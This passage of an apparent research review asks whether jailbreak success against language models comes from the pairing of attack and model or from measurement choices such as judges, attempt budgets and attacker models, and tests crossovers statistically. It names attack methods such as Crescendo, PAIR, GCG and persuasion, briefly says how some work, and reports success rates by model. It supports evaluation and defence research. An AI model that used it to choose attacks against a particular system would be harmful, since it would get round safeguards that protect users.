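| Cybersecurity, tree search | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Cybersecurity, persuasion | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Within individual harm categories, some rankings reverse in ways that the overall rates don't show. On requests about crime and economic harm, persuasion succeeds more often than tree search on Fable 5.1, with 160 successes against 115 out of about 1,020 requests, but clearly less often on Opus 4.8. On child safety, Fable 5.1 is the safest of the three models under tree search and the least safe under persuasion.

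Unfortunately, both involve Fable 5.1, which Franco tested in a later round with a newer attacker model. For tree search, Franco also changed the model that scores prompts during the search. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help every attack by about the same amount, whereas successes by persuasion were 18 times as common on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 and successes by tree search less than twice as common. But a stronger attacker might well help persuasion more, because persuasion gets a single try at each request and depends entirely on how well the attacker words it, while tree search can repair a poor first prompt. The fall in child-safety failures under tree search is harder to attribute to the attacker, since a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. Franco notes that running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but has not done this.

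Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did face the same attacker. The largest reversal between them is on information and politics. Tree search succeeded 29 times against Opus 4.8 and 39 times against Fable 5, out of roughly 535 requests each, while persuasion did better against Opus 4.8. A difference of ten successes could easily be due to chance.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which reports multi-turn attacks on ten models, has a similar limit. Against MiniMax M2, one of the more resistant models, the attacks succeeded on one of ten requests about violence and seven of ten about privacy. These samples are small, and because the study used a single attack method, it can't show whether another method would find the same weak spots. Results for most requests varied little across the models, with 79 of the 100 requests succeeding against at least eight models, including 19 that succeeded against all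 ten.

### Why pairs might differ

The simplest explanation is that developers train a model against some attacks and not others. R2D2 is the clearest case, because its designers trained it only against GCG and it resisted GCG far better than TAP. Mazeika and colleagues found some improvement against every attack they tried, so even training on a single attack gives broad but uneven protection.

Defences outside the model can be just as selective. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and compares the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that on Vicuna it cut GCG's success rate from 80 to 4 percent, but PAIR's only from 69 to 55. This makes sense because small changes ruin a precisely chosen string of tokens but leave an argument in ordinary English readable. On GPT-3.5, however, the same defence cut PAIR's success rate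 from 71 to 5 percent, and the type of attack doesn't explain this difference between the two models.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attack in which one AI agent learns to jailbreak another, and finds that a model specially trained to resist prompt injection was not protected against this attack. The paper suggests that heavy training against one weakness may erode a model's general caution. If so, this could explain why SafeRL's ASR under GCG nearly doubled after extra safety training, but nobody seems to have tested that on SafeRL.

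There is also evidence that a defence can stop attacks it wasn't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44 percent of attacks on average. Training on plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG together gave 96.58 percent, while training on GCG alone gave 97.18 percent and on handwritten jailbreaks alone 98.32 percent. If the defence worked only against attacks in its training data, the first figure should have been much lower. One attack could still succeed often despite such a high average, but the result shows that uneven protection isn't inevitable.

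Another explanation, which *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) summarizes from earlier work, is "mismatched generalization", in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. A model that reads database queries fluently can understand a harmful request written as a query, even if it learned to refuse such requests only in plain English.

Fang and colleagues' results for structured formats fit this. Attacks that write the request as code, a query or an equation had the highest average success rate of any type of disguise, at 66.0 percent across the ten targets. On GPT-5.1 they averaged 65.2 percent, compared with 26.0 percent for attacks that encode or scramble the request. On GPT-OSS-120B they averaged 2.1 percent. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which gives attackers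 an opening, while OpenAI may have tuned GPT-OSS-120B to refuse suspicious templates. Only three of the 30 attacks use structured formats, though. GPT-OSS-120B can also read code, so skill may be necessary for these attacks to work but can't fully explain why they do.

A model can also avoid giving a harmful response in two quite different ways. It can decline to engage, or it can engage and leave out the harmful part. The success rate combines the two:

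ASR = share of attempts answered × share of answers that are harmful

Franco separated them by setting aside attempts that got an empty response:

| % | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts answered, both attacks | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Harmful answers, tree search | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Harmful answers, persuasion | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Under tree search, Fable 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it answers less often. When it does answer, its answers are harmful nearly as often as Opus 4.8's. Under persuasion, it also answers less often, but most of its advantage comes from giving less harmful answers. A model can therefore resist two attacks in different ways, and making Fable 5 less evasive might increase how often it produces harmful answers much more under one attack than the other.

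Each persuasion percentage covers only the attempts that one model answered, and these differ between models. Franco misreads the figures as a comparison of prompts that all three models answered. If Fable 5 does not answer the most dangerous requests, those it does answer may be milder than those Opus 4.8 answered. A fair comparison would use only the requests that every model answered under the same attack.

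The distinction between refusing and resisting also suggests which attacks should do well on which models. According to earlier work reviewed in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model trained this way can refuse a plain request and still be quite likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Attacks that control how the answer starts should therefore beat attacks that rephrase the question, but only on models whose training has this flaw.

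Attackers can also create the match between attack and model, by developing an attack against one model until it fits that model's weaknesses. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to run multi-turn conversations, with a target's responses as feedback. After training against a small Qwen2.5 model, it succeeded 90.94 percent of the time on models from the same family and 42.05 percent on others. When it was trained instead against two other families at once, it averaged 85.85 percent on those families and 89.60 percent on Qwen, which was not part of that training.

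This suggests that specialization comes partly from training the attacker narrowly, and that a broader attack might shrink the interaction. But Qwen may instead be easy to break, since an attacker trained only on gpt-oss also did well on Qwen2.5 and less well on Llama 3.1. In *David vs. Goliath*, too, the learned attack reached 57.8 percent on DeepSeek V3.1, while Llama 4 refused more often under attack (30.1 percent) than without it (19.2 percent).

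### The reply: uneven cells are not yet crossovers

Most of these numbers are consistent with the view that robustness is general. The range from 0 to 94 percent on GPT-5.1 shows that some attacks are much stronger than others against that model. The range would be just as wide if each attack had the same success rate on every other model, in which case there would be no interaction. An attack may also range from 0 to 100 percent across models simply because the models differ in robustness. The 82 percent on GPT-OSS-120B fits this view too, because the decoding attack behind it also succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one would expect a very strong attack to break a robust model.

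To show a crossover, a study has to test at least two attacks on at least two targets, and the difference between the attacks has to change sign from one target to the other by more than the measurement error. The results for the interleaving and decoding attacks meet this standard, but the overall rates in Franco's study do not.

Even a clear crossover may make little difference to an attacker. The results in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* for four older models show why:

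| ASR, % | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Prompt with random search | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

Handwritten prompts beat PAIR by 21 points on Vicuna and lose to it by 71 on GPT-3.5. But the last attack, which combines a fixed prompt with randomly searched additional text, comes first on three models and trails by one point on the fourth. A red-teamer who always used it would lose almost nothing by ignoring the interaction. Patching may also explain the crossover. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. That would explain three zeros for prompts that anyone could find online, without any deeper difference between the models.

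Timm and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI also provide evidence that the ranking of models can stay stable even when techniques and models interact. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five dangerous domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

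| Universal attacks found | Random | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only with one model or in certain domains. The models nevertheless ranked the same under the random and expert attacks. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so better attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses more often. But both sets draw on the same techniques, which makes agreement more likely.

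The zeros are weak evidence of how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compare. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a target's responses because of the cost. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, against which fixed attacks tend to make little progress. Franco's tree search, which adapts, broke Fable 5 on about one request in twenty.

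## The view that many reversals come from the measurement

Each number in the table depends on the judge, the attempt budget, the attack's settings and the model that writes the attack prompts, as well as on the target model and the attack. If any of these measurement choices raises some numbers more than others, it can produce a reversal that readers mistake for a fact about the target models. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 raise this concern because it faced a newer attacker model than the other two targets did.

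If many reversals come from the measurement, they should appear and disappear when a tester changes the procedure but keeps the same target models. They should also be rarer in tables where all the results were collected under the same conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if the quantities being estimated are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing one attack's best result in fifty tries with another's single try fails the first condition, and more data would not fix it. It is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A judge that mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones fails the second condition, because it makes the measured rates wrong even when the quantities are comparable.

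### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model uses a rubric from the StrongREJECT benchmark to judge whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

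| Average ASR over three models, % | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the answer back. It ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successful attacks because they contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm.

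The judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, never succeeds according to the classifier but succeeds on more than a third of requests according to the rubric. The rubric-based judge is not a proven standard either, because Nguyen and colleagues did not validate it against independent human labels, and the Qwen3 model that serves as the judge also wrote the persuasion prompts that it ranked first.

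The ranking of the models varies less between judges than the ranking of the attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna is the weakest model and Llama 2 the most robust under all three judges, so Nguyen and colleagues claim reversals only for attacks. This is a weak test of whether model rankings are stable, though, because there are only three models and Vicuna is far behind the others under two of the judges.

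### How a biased judge imitates an interaction

A judge that favours one attack's style can create an attack-by-model interaction where none exists. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for what a judge reports:

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If these rates differ between two attacks, the measured order can be the opposite of the true one. The same formula applies across targets.

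Suppose attack A truly beats attack B by ten points on both models, so there is no interaction. The judge makes no mistakes about A, but B produces long, fluent answers that sound harmful. The judge marks 90 percent of B's real successes and 20 percent of its failures as successes.

| ASR, % | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, true and measured | 60 | 20 |
| Attack B, true | 50 | 10 |
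| Attack B, measured | 55 | 27 |

Attack A has the higher measured success rate on model X, and attack B has the higher rate on model Y. The judge treats both models the same way, but attacks fail more often on Y, so there are more failures for the judge to miscount as successes.

Judge errors that depend only on the attack can't produce every kind of reversal. With such errors, the measured ASR for each attack is a linear function of the true ASR. The line slopes upwards as long as the judge is more likely to mark a real success as a success than to mark a failure as one, so the models keep their true order under each attack. The errors can still change the order of the attacks from one model to another. Similarly, errors that depend only on the model preserve the order of the attacks against each model but can change the order of the models from one attack to another. If the true table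 has no interaction, both kinds of reversal can appear together only when the errors depend on the particular pair of attack and model.

Some evidence supports this view. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from five attacks on four models. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, HarmBench's judge was right about 45 percent of the time for plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for those to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper attributes such differences to the combination of attack and model, although the balanced sample averages fewer than 140 responses per combination.

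The title refers to the finding that the judges did little better than chance. This probably overstates how bad they are in ordinary use, because the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to disputed responses, which matter most when an attack produces many of them.

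The paper also reports that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, because they share weaknesses. Requiring agreement from four of five judges, as Franco did, therefore protects less against error than it would if the judges were independent.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale but without human labels. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and compared HarmBench's judge with a StrongREJECT judge on about 5.3 million responses. HarmBench's judge gave higher success rates, as expected from its looser definition of success, but the difference was as large as 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, and much smaller for others. The size of the disagreement between the judges differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

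### Judges and the order of models

Two other studies changed the judge and checked whether the ranking of the models changed. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five safety benchmarks into a set of requests and a scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions, rubric and threshold. They then tested 13 open models with every combination of request set and scorer. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers graded the same answer, so chance differences in the answers can't explain differences between scorers.

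Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's share of responses rated unsafe varied when they changed only the scorer or only the requests. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the scorer produced more variation for 8 of the 13 models, which they call suggestive rather than conclusive. One scorer rated 97 percent of the answers to its own benchmark's requests as unsafe, while another rated about 12 percent of the same answers as unsafe.

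A scorer that is harsh on every model raises the unsafe rates without changing the order of the models, so rankings are better evidence than rates. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the scorer that rated nearly everything unsafe and ranked the models under each remaining combination. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been removed were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, especially those fine-tuned for a specialty, and one finance model ranged over nine places.

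Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change a model's measured safety. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm on one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge graded six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Because the wording affected some models more than others, this is an interaction between judge and model.

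The rankings changed less than those figures suggest. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.89 across the 12 sets of instructions. Six models make 15 pairs, so two rankings put about one pair in opposite orders on average. When Zhang also varied the judge model, tau fell to 0.74, which means about two pairs were in opposite orders. DeepSeek V3 was almost always the least safe and MiniMax M2 usually the safest, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed places.

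Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful depends on interpretation. A tester concerned with weapons or cybercrime has less reason to worry about the judge's wording.

The way a benchmark scores ambiguous answers can also change the rankings. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on benchmarks that give half a point to an answer that neither helps nor refuses. They then recalculated the rankings after counting these answers as safe or harmful, leaving them out, or giving them other partial scores. On HarmBench, where GPT-4o rated 55 percent of answers ambiguous, the ranks of the 16 models used to compare judges varied by 7.4 places on average. On a set of short,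 simple requests with 6 percent ambiguous answers, they varied by less than one place. Larger models give far fewer ambiguous answers, so the problem mostly affects small ones.

All three studies mainly used requests without a jailbreak. They show that judges can reorder models that are close together, but someone who thinks robustness is general would also expect changes there. They give little reason to dismiss a reversal between models that are far apart.

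### Attempt budgets

If an attack has the same probability p of success on every try, and the tries are independent, its probability of succeeding at least once in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose attack A always succeeds on 30 percent of requests and never on the rest, while each try of attack B has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on any request. With one try per request, A leads by 30 percent to 5. More tries don't help A, but B's success rate rises to 26.5 percent with six tries, 30.2 percent with seven, and 92 percent with fifty. The ranking therefore reverses at seven tries, even though the attacks and the model are the same.

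A single-try ASR can't predict this. If A instead had a 30 percent chance on every try at every request, its single-try ASR would still be 30 percent, but its ASR after seven tries would be 92 percent. The ASR after several tries depends on how the chances are spread over the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are, made the success probabilities of individual requests much more varied, while the average single-try ASR hardly moved except at the highest settings.

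Testers often compare attacks with very different budgets. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception got one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request could draw up to 25. According to the rubric-based judge, the results were:

| ASR, % | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 4 | 64 |

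The crossover in the original table, which makes Vicuna look especially vulnerable to rewriting, seems to depend on the attacks' unequal response budgets. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on Vicuna with at most five responses for each attack. DeepInception rose to 66 percent and rewriting fell to 16, turning rewriting's 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit and giving Vicuna the same order as the other two models. They did not rerun Llama 2 and Qwen3, but more tries for DeepInception and fewer for rewriting should only widen DeepInception's lead there.

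Nguyen and colleagues don't attribute the full 82-point change to the number of responses. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points, and they ran each version only once.

Repeating a plain request can succeed more often than using an attack. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when asked once. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated each one unchanged 100 times, the rubric-based judge found at least one success for half of them. Under the same judge, none of the eight attacks exceeded 30 percent on that model, though none had as many tries. For the repeated plain requests, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100 percent, partly because it counted incoherent responses as successes, while an informal reading by the researchers gave about 42 percent. To show what an attack adds, a tester would have to give the plain request the same number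 of tries.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, fifty failed attempts will produce at least one false success 39.5 percent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows this with best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the response most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

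A crossover can also depend on the budget even when both attacks get the same number of tries. Suppose attack A works on 90 percent of requests to model X and 30 percent of requests to model Y, and retrying it on the others doesn't help, while each try of attack B has a 15 percent chance of working on X and a 5 percent chance on Y. With a single try, A is six times as successful as B on both models. With ten tries per request, A still leads on X, by 90 percent to 80, but trails on Y, by 30 percent to 40. The reversal is real for an attacker who has ten tries, but it doesn't occur with only one.

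### Settings and variants

The name of an attack usually covers many versions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and filtering of the search. Its ASR ranged from 71 to 85 percent, but was 47 percent without a system prompt. On Llama 2, an error in the handling of one white-space token cut GCG's ASR from 91 to 63 percent. Llama 2 begins each reply with that token, so the error would lower GCG's ASR on Llama 2 but not on a model that begins its replies differently.

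A default setting may also explain part of the clearest interaction in HarmBench, where R2D2 protects far better against GCG and AutoDAN than against TAP. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG and AutoDAN both try to make the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, and that R2D2's training used the same kind of phrase. Attacks such as TAP, in which another model rewrites the request, depend much less on that phrase. Beyer and colleagues warn that a defence trained this way can become brittle when an attack aims for something else. If so, GCG might do much better against R2D2 if it used a different phrase.

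Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures for the differences between versions of an attack:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − average ASR) ÷ best ASR

union coverage = requests broken by at least one variant ÷ all requests

Variant sensitivity is 0 when every version does equally well and approaches 1 when only one version works. Union coverage measures how often an attacker succeeds by trying every version. PAIR was tested on Mistral 7B with three prompt templates and conversations of one to three rounds. The best version succeeded on 69 percent of requests and the average was 39.7 percent, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.425. Union coverage was 88 percent.

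Both measures depend on the number of attempts as well as the choice of version. The average of 39.7 percent includes the shorter conversations, in which PAIR has fewer chances. Among the three-round versions alone, the average is 59 percent and variant sensitivity falls to 0.145. Under union coverage, the attacker gets one attempt with every version. With one round, the best template succeeded on 24 percent of requests and the three together on 48 percent. But if every request had a 24 percent chance on each try, using the best template three times would reach 56 percent. Showing that the templates succeed on different requests would require comparing them with repeated tries of a single template.

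Their other attack teaches the model a private code and then makes the request in that code. Its results bear more directly on reversals. Of 36 settings, the one that worked best on Mistral 7B succeeded 81 percent of the time on that model but only 1 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, where a different setting reached 17 percent. A tester who tuned the attack on Mistral and reused that setting on Llama would conclude that the attack hardly works there. Any other attack that scored between 1 and 17 percent on Llama would rank above or below this one depending on the setting.

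### Attacker models

Many attacks use a language model to write their prompts, and changing that model can matter as much as changing the attack. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing models that accept images and sound as well as text, ran three such attacks on six target models: Crescendo, Violent Durian and PAIR. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, while Violent Durian pressures the target from the start with urgency and false authority. For 50 of the requests, Wang and colleagues replaced the attacker model, GPT-4o, with DeepSeek-V3.

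| Average ASR, % | GPT-4o as attacker | DeepSeek-V3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 25 | 69 |
| PAIR | 69 | 83 |
| Violent Durian | 25 | 40 |

PAIR stays in front, so the averages don't reverse. But Crescendo goes from being level with Violent Durian to leading it by 29 points, and a study that used GPT-4o as the attacker on one target and DeepSeek on another could easily find a crossover between the two attacks. These results also contradict Franco's assumption that a newer attacker helps every attack by about the same amount. Crescendo gained about three times as many points as the other two attacks, and the gains are also unequal in log-odds.

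### The reply: large gaps remain under fixed conditions

Someone who thinks vulnerability belongs to the attack-model pair can accept all of this and ask for tables that keep the judge, the budget and the attacker the same for every target, so that changes in those conditions can't explain differences between targets. *Jailbreak Foundry*, which uses a single judge, has very large crossovers, and so does HarmBench. In their main results, Wang and colleagues also keep the attacker model the same. Every attack used GPT-4o as the attacker and had up to ten turns, and GPT-5.2 judged all the responses. Each cell is based on about 200 requests.

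| ASR, % | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, full compliance | 50 | 20 |
| Violent Durian, full compliance | 31 | 72 |
| Crescendo, full or partial | 84 | 67 |
| Violent Durian, full or partial | 45 | 80 |

Crescendo leads Violent Durian by 19 points on Gemini and trails it by 52 on Qwen. The models' ranking also reverses, since Gemini is the more vulnerable model under Crescendo and Qwen is under Violent Durian. If attack and model did not interact, a judge biased only towards one attack's style could not produce both reversals. The reversal also remains when the definition of success is loosened to include partial compliance.

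The judge may still make errors specific to particular attack-model pairs. In a validation sample, people agreed with only 58 percent of its verdicts of full compliance, mostly because they doubted whether a response was fully or only partly compliant. If roughly 58 percent of Violent Durian's successes on Qwen were real, its ASR there would be about 42 percent, still twice Crescendo's uncorrected figure. Crescendo's lead on Gemini is less secure under the strict definition, because applying the same discount to Crescendo alone would cut its ASR from 50 percent to 29, just below Violent Durian's. Counting partial compliance as success avoids most of that doubt and leaves Crescendo 39 points ahead.

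Better judging doesn't necessarily reduce the interaction, either. When Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models, interaction accounted for 16 percent of the sum of squares under keyword matching, 12 percent under the classifier and 30 percent under the rubric. If interaction came mainly from crude judging, the rubric should have shown less of it than keyword matching. The difference arises partly because keyword matching puts many cells near 100 percent and the classifier puts many near zero, which leaves less room for the models to differ. The unequal budgets affect all three figures.

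One crossover in that table appears under two quite different judges. On Llama 2, GCG beats AutoDAN by 34 percent to 4 under keyword matching and by 18 to 0 under the rubric. On Vicuna, AutoDAN beats GCG by 100 to 90 under keyword matching and by 64 to 34 under the rubric. Under the classifier, GCG leads on both models. HarmBench, which used its own judge, also found GCG far ahead on Llama 2, but found the two attacks almost level on Vicuna.

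Holding conditions fixed shows that a reversal comes from the pair under those conditions, but not that it would occur under others. Wang and colleagues found their crossover with GPT-4o running the attacks. With DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, Crescendo gained 44 points on average and Violent Durian gained 15. That 29-point difference is more than half of Crescendo's deficit on Qwen. PAIR had the highest rate of full compliance on all six targets, so a red-teamer who used only PAIR would not have seen the reversal.

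## How to tell a real crossover from noise and from the choice of scale

One attack can beat another on one target and lose to it on the next by chance, even when the judge, budget and attacker model are held fixed. The three views differ first on how many reversals would remain after accounting for chance. The choice of scale also matters, because an interaction measured in percentage points can shrink or change direction when the same results are expressed in log-odds.

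### Sampling error

If an attack's true success rate is p and a tester tries n requests, the standard error of the measured ASR is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 requests and a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 10 points if their errors are independent. With 400 requests per cell, these standard errors fall to about 2.5 and 3.5 points.

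Errors of this size easily produce false reversals. Suppose attack A truly leads attack B by 10 points on each of two targets, and the tester uses 50 requests per cell. The measured lead has the wrong sign about 16 percent of the time on each target, so the two targets show a reversal about 27 percent of the time. The false reversal rate falls to about 4 percent if the true lead is 20 points, and to less than 1 percent if the lead is still 10 points but the tester uses 400 requests per cell.

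Testers usually give both attacks the same requests, which makes the comparison more precise if the attacks tend to succeed on the same ones. Suppose attack A breaks 30 of 50 requests and attack B breaks 20. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 9.8 points for A's 20-point lead. If A broke every request that B broke and ten more, the standard error is 5.7 points. Calculating this second figure requires each attack's result on each request, which most papers don't report.

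These formulas account for luck in the choice of requests but not in the attack's own search, which may go better on a second run. Mazeika and colleagues had their targets always pick the most likely next token, so resending a prompt would give the same response, and only rerunning the attack would show how much its search varies.

### Tests for a change of order

Azzalini and Cox (1984) published a test that can detect a crossover between two attacks, A and B, on two targets. Moro and Denis (1997) used it on crop trials in *Selecting genotypes by clustering, for qualitative genotype by environment interaction*. The tester divides A's lead over B on each target by the standard error of that lead, and declares a crossover if the two ratios have opposite signs and both exceed a cutoff in absolute value.

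To find the cutoff, suppose the attacks are truly equal on both targets, and let q be the chance that one ratio passes the cutoff in a given direction. A false crossover occurs when the two ratios pass it in opposite directions, which can happen in two ways, so its probability is 2q². Setting this to 5 percent gives q = √(0.05/2) = 0.158, which puts the cutoff at about one standard error.

That is too lenient if one of the leads is real. When A truly beats B by a wide margin on the first target and ties with it on the second, chance produces a false crossover about 16 percent of the time. Gail and Simon's 1985 test, designed for clinical trials, guards against this. With two targets, it requires both leads to exceed 1.645 standard errors.

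The test also works with more than two conditions. For example, it can be used to check whether one of two models in the 3-by-3 HarmBench example, Llama 2 7B and R2D2, is safer than the other under all three attacks. The test takes the difference between the models under each attack, divides it by its standard error and squares the result.

| | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 minus R2D2, points | +27.0 | −51.5 | −16.5 |
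| Standard error, points | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Squared ratio | 107 | 329 | 75 |

The squared ratios sum to 107 for the positive differences and about 403 for the negative ones. The test statistic Q is the smaller sum. If one model were truly at least as safe as the other under every attack, one sum would contain only noise, so Q should be small.

The manual for a statistics package, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, describes how to get a p-value from Q. The hardest case to tell from a crossover is one in which one difference is very large and all the others are truly zero, so that each of the others falls on the wrong side half the time. With three attacks, this gives

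p-value = ½ × P(χ²₁ > Q) + ¼ × P(χ²₂ > Q)

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. The p-value reaches 5 percent at Q = 4.23. The observed value of 107 is about 25 times as large, so sampling error can't explain this crossover.

*Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) points out that the test assumes the differences are independent and their standard errors known. HarmBench breaks the first assumption by using the same 400 requests for every attack. A request that R2D2 answers readily can raise its ASR under both TAP and AutoDAN, which makes the sum on one side more variable. In the extreme case, where two truly zero differences always move together, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to about 7 percent. The two models also share requests, which probably makes the standard errors in the table too large and so lowers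 the false alarm rate. Neither effect matters much for a Q of 107, but in a closer case the tester should resample whole requests, keeping all the results for each request together, and see how often the reversal disappears.

Some reported reversals fail even the simple test. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 switch ranks depending on how many of the five judges must agree. When four must agree, Fable 5.1 is less safe by 2.4 points, or more than eight standard errors. When only one judge is required, Opus 4.8 is less safe by 0.5 points, which is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance.

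### Thousands of chances to find a reversal

A table with 30 attacks and 10 targets, the size of the one in *Jailbreak Foundry*, has 435 pairs of attacks and 45 pairs of targets. A crossover could therefore appear in any of 19,575 sets of four cells. Testing each set with a 5 percent false alarm rate could flag almost a thousand crossovers even if none were real.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5 percent significance level by the number of comparisons. For 19,575 comparisons, this raises Gail and Simon's cutoff from 1.645 to about 4.6 standard errors. With 50 requests per cell and rates near 50 percent, both leads would have to exceed about 46 percentage points.

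The largest crossover in *Jailbreak Foundry* doesn't quite meet this standard. The decoding attack leads the interleaving attack by 82 points on GPT-OSS-120B, and that lead is clearly real. On GPT-5.1 it trails by at least 23 points, or about 3.2 standard errors, which would be convincing if the comparison had been chosen in advance. The reversal is unlikely to be luck even if it was picked as the most striking result in the table, but in that case both attacks should be rerun on both models.

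Franco's results by harm category have the same problem on a smaller scale. On crime and economic harm, tree search leads persuasion by 5.5 standard errors on Opus 4.8 and trails it by 2.9 on Fable 5.1. With ten categories and three pairs of models, there are 30 chances to find such a reversal, which raises the cutoff to 2.9 standard errors. This makes the result borderline, even before considering the change of attacker model.

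Crop scientists work with tables just as large. Moro and Denis analyzed 41 varieties at seven locations, which gives 17,220 sets of four. They grouped varieties under a leader that the others in the group seldom beat, and kept splitting groups until no leader had a significant crossover with a member. This left six groups and four single varieties. The groups still contained 52 apparent crossovers, none significant at the 5 percent level. When they used Gail and Simon's test with a correction for the number of comparisons, which they took from a 1988 paper by Baker, they needed only four groups and three single varieties. But five varieties in those larger groups still had significant crossovers under the test for single sets of four.

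### Counting reversals in HarmBench

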